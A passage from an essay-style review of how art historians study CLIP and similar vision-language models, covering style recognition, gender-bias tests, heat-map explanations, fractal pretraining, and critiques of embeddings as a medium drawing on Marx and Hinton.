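Style was much harder to identify. With captions of the form "an artwork in [style] style", the weakest version of CLIP ranked the correct style first for 31.6% of the works, and the best did so for 45.7%. Many of the mistakes confused neighbouring styles, such as Impressionism and Post-Impressionism. CLIP also defaulted to "Academic" for works from several other styles. A historian who used CLIP to count the works of each style in a collection would therefore get different totals from different versions, even though they all come from one company.

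A very small difference in similarity can decide CLIP's label. CLIP mislabelled one Post-Impressionist painting as "Academic" because its similarity to that label was 0.171, compared with 0.167 for the correct style. If these were the only two captions, CLIP's softmax at its maximum scale factor of 100 would convert the scores to about 60% and 40%. Small gaps between the scores for "naked" and "nude" should be interpreted with the same caution.

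Asperti and colleagues also compared CLIP with people, using 953 AI-generated imitations of historical paintings. People had rated how well each image followed its prompt. CLIP's scores correlated at about 0.4 with these ratings, while different people's ratings correlated at about 0.7 with each other. One prompt asked for two knights fighting on horseback, but the image contained only one knight. People marked it down, but CLIP's score did not reflect the missing knight. CLIP is therefore a poor substitute for human viewers, but the comparison helps show where its judgments differ from theirs.

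CLIP identified the intended style of these imitations about as often as that of real paintings, although Asperti and colleagues found the imitations unconvincing. The researchers suspect that CLIP and the image generators share a bias, because many generators use CLIP in training or to guide their output. If so, CLIP was partly recognising its own influence on the images, which makes this the study's clearest case of entanglement between model and corpus.

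In *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts*, Singh, Bhatia and Joshi (2026) tried more directly to separate the effects of the model from those of the collection. They tested whether CLIP gives lower value to art by women, using 743 works from the Metropolitan Museum, 534 by men and 209 by women. They compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, a model of the same design trained on two billion image-text pairs from LAION. They used three pairs of prompts, one of which contrasted "an important masterpiece of fine art" with "a minor, forgettable work of art". A work's score was its probability for the flattering prompt minus its probability for the unflattering one, averaged over the three pairs.

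Neither model showed a statistically significant difference between men and women, with or without controls for medium, century and the shape of the image. The data also allowed Singh and colleagues to rule out differences larger than a quarter of a standard deviation. But the average score depended heavily on the prompt and the model. These are the averages for the works by men:

| Prompt pair | OpenAI's CLIP | OpenCLIP |
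|---|---|---|
| Masterpiece or minor work | −0.004 | +0.120 |
| Museum-quality or amateur | +0.028 | −0.051 |
| Influential artwork or decorative craft object | −0.034 | +0.002 |

For every pair, the two models give averages of opposite sign for the same works. With OpenCLIP, the works lean towards "masterpiece" under one wording and towards "amateur" under another. Anyone using only one model and one pair could have mistaken the result for a fact about the museum's art.

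Medium, century, image shape and the artist's gender together explained less than 2% of the variation in scores. Singh and colleagues infer that the scores are close to a "noise floor" and too coarse to prove that CLIP is fair. Their caution is sensible, but "noise" is the wrong word because CLIP gives the same picture the same score every time. The remaining variation must come from differences between the images that those four variables miss.

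The museum's records also limit the result. Singh and colleagues started with 1,500 works and excluded 618 because they could not assign a gender to the maker. More than a third of the excluded works were textiles, which catalogues often left unattributed when women made them. About three-quarters of the works they tested were paintings. The study therefore provides little evidence about the objects for which a bias against craft would matter most.

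Another approach is to find which part of a picture produced a score. A heat map could show, for instance, whether the "nude" score of *Odalisque* came from the body or the cushions. Schneider (2026) tested seven methods for making such maps for CLIP in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*. Schneider takes up the phrase "vector imaginary" and asks how anyone can interpret search results from a model with "an unacknowledged theory of vision".

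Schneider used two sets of artworks, ArtDL and IconArt, in which people had drawn boxes around saints, their attributes and other motifs. For each map, the computer drew a box around the largest highlighted area. A result counted as correct if the overlap between the two boxes was at least half of the total area they covered. On ArtDL, the best method was correct 30% of the time and the worst 7%, although both used the same CLIP network on the same pictures. On IconArt, the best method was correct 15% of the time. Small motifs were especially hard to find.

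The gap between 30% and 7% must come from the explanation methods, since nothing else changed. A heat map can therefore mislead in its own way, so a historian who uses one to interpret CLIP also needs to examine the method that produced it.

### Users and sceptics

People still use CLIP on historical collections, and for some tasks they have good reason. In *A multimodal turn in Digital Humanities*, Smits and Wevers (2023) argue that it opens up new ways to explore combinations of images and text at scale, and they report high accuracy in zero-shot classification. They applied it to material such as magic lantern slides, the glass pictures that lecturers and entertainers projected before cinema.

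A person can check a sample of the slides and count CLIP's mistakes, so entanglement does less harm with the slides than in the naked/nude experiment, where nobody has correct answers to compare against. Even if the error rate is low, the mistakes may fall mostly on one kind of picture, so the sample has to include unusual slides too.

Drimmer and Nygren (2023), in *Art History and AI*, are far more sceptical. Both are art historians, and Nygren had led a project on whether computers could help attribute old master paintings. They propose ten axioms for research with AI, beginning with "The history of art is not a problem to be solved". Another is that artworks are not pixels, so an argument from digital images is at most about the digitised copy. The calibration cards in the "Mondrian" search illustrate their concern.

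They also warn that AI will reinforce existing hierarchies, because it extends patterns from the past and works best where museums already have plenty of data. They would accept fewer and slower projects, and want professional bodies to issue guidelines. In their view, art historians who do not understand the statistics behind a model should be wary of drawing strong conclusions from it.

Impett and Offert agree with much of this, but they want art historians to study these models because museums and scholars are already adopting them. Their approach also avoids part of the objection about pixels. If the claim is about CLIP, it does not matter that CLIP receives a photograph of a sculpture rather than the sculpture itself.

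The objection still applies when Impett and Offert make claims about the art, because their experiments reveal little about it. They observe that most painted nudity in the Chicago sample is female, which anyone could see by looking at the pictures. The entanglement of model and images could in principle teach us about both, but so far nearly everything new they have learned from it is about CLIP.

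### What closed models prevent

Impett and Offert put 2D CLIP and the mapping tool online, so anyone can repeat the experiments with other words or pictures. This is possible because CLIP's weights are public, unlike those of the closed systems that Impett warns about in *They are locking the black boxes*. He argues there that models such as CLIP produce their own "optical strata", echoing the art historian Heinrich Wölfflin, who held that seeing has a history made up of such layers. Scholars need access to the models to study those layers.

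A closed chat model may describe a painting as naked or nude, but it gives the user only words. The user cannot recover the underlying scores, plot 1,000 pictures on the same chart or check which part of the network led to that choice of word. The company may also replace the model before anyone can repeat the test. Researchers can still ask closed models many questions and compare the answers, and they can keep running experiments on open encoders such as SigLIP 2.

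## How the vector space and the architecture shape what a model sees

Training CLIP on other pictures and captions would probably change its maps of Paris and its scores for "nude", but it would still turn every picture into a vector and compare vectors by cosine similarity. Impett thinks this procedure is biased too. In the abstract of their 2025 talk, Impett and Offert write that the bias of large visual models lies partly in "the logic of representation itself". Impett has applied this idea to network architecture, the sequence of calculations that engineers set before training, and he and Offert have applied it to the vector space.

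### The wiring of a network

Impett sets out his argument about architecture in "Scopic regimes of neural wiring", a short research statement for AI Forensics. A scopic regime is a culture's dominant way of organising sight, such as linear perspective. Engineers invented the wiring of a neural network, so Impett wants to study the "ideologies of vision" in its components, including max-pooling, skip connections, attention layers and loss functions. People often think of the wiring of the eye and brain as natural, and of culture as coming in through experience. Critics who apply this idea to machines look for culture only in the training data.

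Max-pooling is the easiest of these to follow. A convolutional network, the dominant type in computer vision in the 2010s, slides small filters across a picture. Each filter produces a high number wherever its pattern occurs, for instance a vertical edge. Max-pooling divides the resulting grid of numbers into small blocks and keeps only the largest number in each. Here are three invented blocks, with averaging for comparison:

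| Filter's responses in the block | Max-pooling | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 0, 0, 0 | 9 | 2.25 |
| 0, 0, 0, 9 | 9 | 2.25 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 |

Max-pooling gives the rest of the network the same output for all three blocks. That output records that the pattern occurs somewhere in the block, but not where or how often. This helps a network recognise a cat anywhere in the frame, but it could make it harder to tell dense hatching from a single stroke. Engineers chose max-pooling before the network processed any pictures, so Impett is right that training data cannot explain everything.

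It is much less clear how much such a choice affects a trained model. Each block covers a tiny area, and other filters may preserve what one filter loses. Engineers also often replace components, and the most widely used versions of CLIP cut the picture into square patches and have no max-pooling. Impett's statement describes a research programme and gives no measurements.

Asperti and colleagues tested nine versions of CLIP on paintings, and their results offer some indirect evidence that architecture matters. OpenAI trained all nine on the same image–text pairs, yet some identified styles much better than others. The training data cannot explain this difference, but size or image resolution might, because the versions differ in these as well as in architecture. Isolating the effect of one component would require training two networks that are identical except for that component.

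### A network trained on fractals

Impett gives the example of a convolutional network trained only on fractals, shapes that repeat their pattern at smaller scales. He writes that this produces a workable vision algorithm "with no extrinsic training data", and that the algorithm "obviously" still has a way of seeing.

His description fits an experiment in *Pre-training without Natural Images* by Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021). Their program drew each fractal by picking between two and eight random rules for moving a point, then repeatedly applying one of them at random and marking the point's new position. Each set of rules defined a category, and small changes to the rules gave 1,000 different images per category. Kataoka and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell 1,000 or 10,000 of these categories apart, so nobody had to take or label a photograph.

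After this first stage, they trained the network further on the labelled images of each test, most of which were photographs. The figures are the percentages of images classified correctly. Omniglot is a set of handwritten characters.

| First stage of training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Omniglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 62.7 | 76.1 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 fractal categories | 94.1 | 77.3 | 71.5 | 29.2 |
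| ImageNet photographs | 96.8 | 84.6 | | 17.5 |

Fractals were a good substitute for photographs when the second stage of training used few images. On ImageNet, which has over a million, the network did better without fractals.

Kataoka and colleagues also froze different numbers of layers in a network trained on 1,000 fractal categories, so that training on photographs could not change them. Freezing the first two groups of layers lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 93.4% to 92.0%. Freezing all the convolutional layers, so that photographs could train only the final classifier, lowered it to 49.4%. Guessing would give 10%, so the fractal filters were of some use for photographs, but the classifier still needed labelled photographs to connect the filters to categories such as "cat".

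The experiment therefore supports Impett less than he suggests. A million fractals are still training data, and Kataoka and colleagues chose how to draw them partly by checking which settings gave the best results on photographs. They also tried other computer-generated patterns in the first stage of training. On CIFAR-10, the same network reached 93.4% after fractals, 90.4% after a cloud-like texture called Perlin noise and 89.7% after Bézier curves. Since only the images changed, they must have made the difference, so any way of seeing the fractal-trained network has comes partly from fractals. It also beat the ImageNet-trained network on a few categories with repeating patterns, such as keyboards and maple trees.

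A better test of the architecture's role would be to freeze a network with random, untrained filters and train only its final classifier. Kataoka and colleagues' results for frozen layers do not include that comparison. Later work is somewhat more favourable to Impett. *Scaling Backwards* (2024) describes a set of 1,000 fractal images that worked at least as well as the original million, and then tries to reduce the number to a single synthetic image. If the first stage of training needs fewer images, it is more plausible that the architecture accounts for much of the model's performance.

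### The vector space as a medium

*Vector Media*, Impett and Offert's book from April 2026, is about embeddings, which nearly all current models use, whatever their components. According to the publisher, it draws on "critical technical practice", an idea from the AI researcher Phil Agre. Agre came to think that the field's technical concepts contained unexamined philosophy, and he wanted people to keep building systems while questioning the assumptions behind them. Impett and Offert therefore look for AI's philosophy in the mathematics of embeddings rather than in the thought experiments of Alan Turing and John Searle.

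Cosine similarity is a good example of such an assumption, and a much clearer case of bias in the form of representation than the fractal network. The angle between two vectors is the same in both directions, so Hamilton's print *Picasso's Meninas* is exactly as similar to Velázquez's painting as the painting is to the print. An art historian would say that the print refers to the painting, not the reverse. Cosine similarity cannot express that difference, whatever the training data. *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) openly adopts symmetry as an assumption, and notes that this follows geometrical rather than psychological models of similarity.

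Impett and Offert trace embeddings from nineteenth-century vector mathematics and probability, through computational biology in the 1980s, to today's multimodal models, which handle several media at once. David Berry, a media theorist who read their book before publication, describes this history in *The Vector Medium* (2026) as running from Grassmann through Barlow to the multimodal model CLIP. Hermann Grassmann was a mathematician who developed an algebra for spaces of any number of dimensions in the 1840s. Horace Barlow was a neuroscientist who argued that the brain recodes sensory input to remove redundancy. In a March 2026 talk, Offert called embedding the provisional endpoint of attempts "to theorize intelligence as compression".

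According to Impett and Offert, computer scientists began in the 1990s to treat embeddings as a way to produce knowledge as well as represent it. Their example is the arithmetic of word analogies. Suppose "king" has the embedding (1, 1), "man" has (0, 1) and "woman" has (0, −1). Then king − man + woman = (1, −1), and if "queen" lies there, the calculation completes the analogy even though nobody entered it. The directions still come from how people use the words, so the result goes beyond any single training sentence but not beyond the training data as a whole.

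The same mathematics works for pictures and sound once a model can embed them. Impett and Offert call the result "media collapse". Berry explains what is new about it by comparing embeddings with ordinary digital files. A JPEG picture and an MP3 recording both consist of bits, but they need different software, and each can be turned back into something to look at or listen to. An embedding keeps only the patterns that training made useful, so the original cannot be rebuilt from it, but people can use a sentence to search for a photograph.

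"Collapse" is too strong a word for some of this. A museum's search engine compares embeddings but then shows the visitor the original pictures. Berry also concedes that "compression" is a theoretical abstraction. Many image generators have skip connections, which carry detail around the narrowest part of the network, so not everything has to pass through the compressed form. A theory of the vector space therefore also has to account for the architecture.

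### Whether images and text share one order

If images and text had really merged into one medium, a model should arrange the same things the same way whether it receives pictures or words. Researchers can check this by extracting a hierarchy of categories from the embeddings.

Keser and colleagues did this with CLIP and the ten categories of CIFAR-10. A clustering program joined the closest embeddings, then joined the resulting groups, until all ten categories formed one tree. The program named each branching point after the nearest concept in a list. A large version of CLIP gave a more plausible tree than a small one. Keser and colleagues explain why the tree matters using frogs, cats, dogs and horses. A model could separate the frog from the mammals, or it could group the animals by the usual backgrounds of their photographs. It might label many pictures correctly either way.

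In *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (2026), Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues extended the method to 13 models, including nine versions of CLIP and two of SigLIP, and to four datasets with 10 to 1,000 categories each. They built trees from images, text descriptions and both together, and compared them with three human-compiled, general-purpose ontologies (SUMO, OpenCyc and YAGO).

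The image and text trees differed considerably. One image tree from SigLIP grouped birds and deer under the label "avifaunal". Text trees matched the human ontologies more closely, but image embeddings were better for telling categories apart, with an average accuracy of 74% against 52% for text embeddings.

The text trees' advantage was statistically significant but small, averaging 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The accuracy gap is large, but Schwalbe and colleagues built the image representation of each category by averaging labelled pictures from the same dataset, which gave it a big advantage over a written description. The trees are also poor summaries of large sets of categories. Classifying pictures by following the tree kept 94% of the models' normal accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 26% on ImageNet.

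Still, the trees are evidence against a complete collapse. Schwalbe and colleagues also cite earlier findings that CLIP puts images and texts in separate regions of its space. The vector space makes images and texts comparable without making them interchangeable.

An ontology in these studies is much narrower than a cultural way of seeing. Schwalbe and colleagues consider only "is a" relations, such as "a cat is an animal". Two models could both place "woman" under "person" and still give their highest "nude" scores to different paintings of women. A tree of such relations also can't represent a preference for central Paris over its suburbs. A tree counts as "plausible" if it agrees with SUMO, OpenCyc or YAGO, which also reflect their compilers' points of view. The method would be more useful for Impett's argument if someone compared the trees with classifications from different cultures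 and periods, or with Iconclass, which art historians use to classify the subjects of pictures.

### Neural exchange value and Hinton's thesis

Impett and Offert say that a cultural object gains "neural exchange value" when it enters a multimodal embedding space and becomes comparable with everything else there. In *Capital*, Karl Marx distinguished a thing's use value from its exchange value. A coat's use value is keeping someone warm, and its exchange value is what it trades for, such as 20 yards of linen. According to the publisher's description, neural exchange value comes from an object's capacity to function as a vector, not from its meaning or context. In a solo talk in January 2026, Offert called such objects "commodities in a new neural economy".

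Impett and Offert found a source for the comparison in the doctoral thesis of Geoffrey Hinton, who later became one of the best-known neural network researchers. Hinton (1977), in *Relaxation and Its Role in Vision*, described a program that looked for a puppet in a drawing of overlapping rectangles. A rectangle might be an upper arm or a calf, and each interpretation affected how the other rectangles could be interpreted, so the program needed a way to choose the best consistent set of interpretations.

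Hinton recalled Marx's argument that goods must share some common essence if people can give them prices. Hypotheses about a picture, he reasoned, must also share something if a program is to trade one against another, and "the obvious candidate is probability". If a hypothesis has probability $p$, its cost can be $-\log p$. Adding the costs is then equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, provided the hypotheses are independent. Take two rival interpretations, each made up of two hypotheses:

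- probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5: cost 0.22 + 0.69 = 0.92 (joint probability 0.40)
- probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3: cost 0.11 + 1.20 = 1.31 (joint probability 0.27)

The first has a lower penalty and is therefore more probable, even though the second contains the single most likely hypothesis. Hinton admitted that it was not obvious how to apply this to perception and that making the probabilities independent was especially hard.

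The passage is genuine, but it does not show that embeddings descend from Marx's ideas. Hinton was comparing explicit hypotheses, such as "this rectangle is a calf", and he noted that giving them scores did not commit anyone to a particular kind of representation, whereas an embedding is a particular kind. The same chapter mentions "futile efforts like perceptrons", the early neural networks from which today's descend.

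Part of the idea carried over into neural networks. In *Optimal Perceptual Inference*, Hinton and Sejnowski (1983) proposed a system that represents the probability of a visual hypothesis as its own probability of being in a particular state at a given moment. CLIP's loss also consists of negative logarithms of probabilities. But statisticians used such logarithms long before 1977, and by 1975 researchers in document search had proposed representing texts as vectors and comparing them by the angle between them, so neither Marx nor Hinton's thesis was needed to arrive at cosine similarity. To show descent from Hinton's argument about exchange, one would need to find later work on embeddings that took it up.

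Berry, in *Real Abstraction Without Exchange*, accepts the likeness to Marx but sees a gap in it. He starts from the philosopher Alfred Sohn-Rethel, who argued that buyers and sellers perform an abstraction without noticing. When they agree on a price, they set aside every difference between a coat and a roll of linen. An encoder also gives unlike things a common measure, but it does so without a market or any buyers or sellers.

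Berry argues that the exchange is missing because Hinton had "consciously and explicitly" borrowed its logic and built it into the design. The thesis cannot support that claim. Berry also notes that Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, acknowledged the influence of Friedrich Hayek, a champion of free markets. If a citation could determine a technology's politics, neural networks would have two opposing politics. Berry's passing remark that past human labour remains present in the encoder is a better answer, because people did write the captions and take the photographs.

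Two things can be comparable in a vector space without being equivalent, so Offert goes too far in calling cultural objects in this space "fungible". If a coat and ten pounds of tea are each worth 20 yards of linen, they are worth the same as each other. But two pictures can be equally similar to a caption without being similar to each other. For example, pictures with the embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) both have a similarity of 0.6 to a caption at (1, 0), but their similarity to each other is −0.28.

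Each model also has its own vector space, and Berry reports that Impett and Offert themselves point out that these spaces are incompatible. He replies that incompatible file formats never divided the digital medium into several media, and that all these models use the same operations. But software can convert a JPEG to a PNG directly, whereas a CLIP vector can't be used in SigLIP 2's space unless someone works out a translation between the two spaces or embeds the original again with SigLIP 2.

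The idea of neural exchange value fits best where a system reduces each vector to one number and people act on that number. For example, developers used the LAION beauty score to select training pictures for Stable Diffusion. A picture's history and meaning counted only if they affected its score. Some people also gained from comparing pictures this way, which brings the analogy closer to a market.

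Geometry can explain how such a score works, but not why a company wants one or who benefits. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) similarly argues that mathematics can describe the properties of high-dimensional spaces but cannot determine what they mean for epistemology. The Marxist vocabulary directs attention to ownership and labour, which Berry, in *Vector Theory*, considers essential to any critique of the vector space. He leaves open whether such a theory adds anything new or only redescribes what engineers already know. For neural exchange value, the answer depends on evidence about institutions, such as whether museums change what they digitise, or publishers change what they charge, because a model can embed their holdings.
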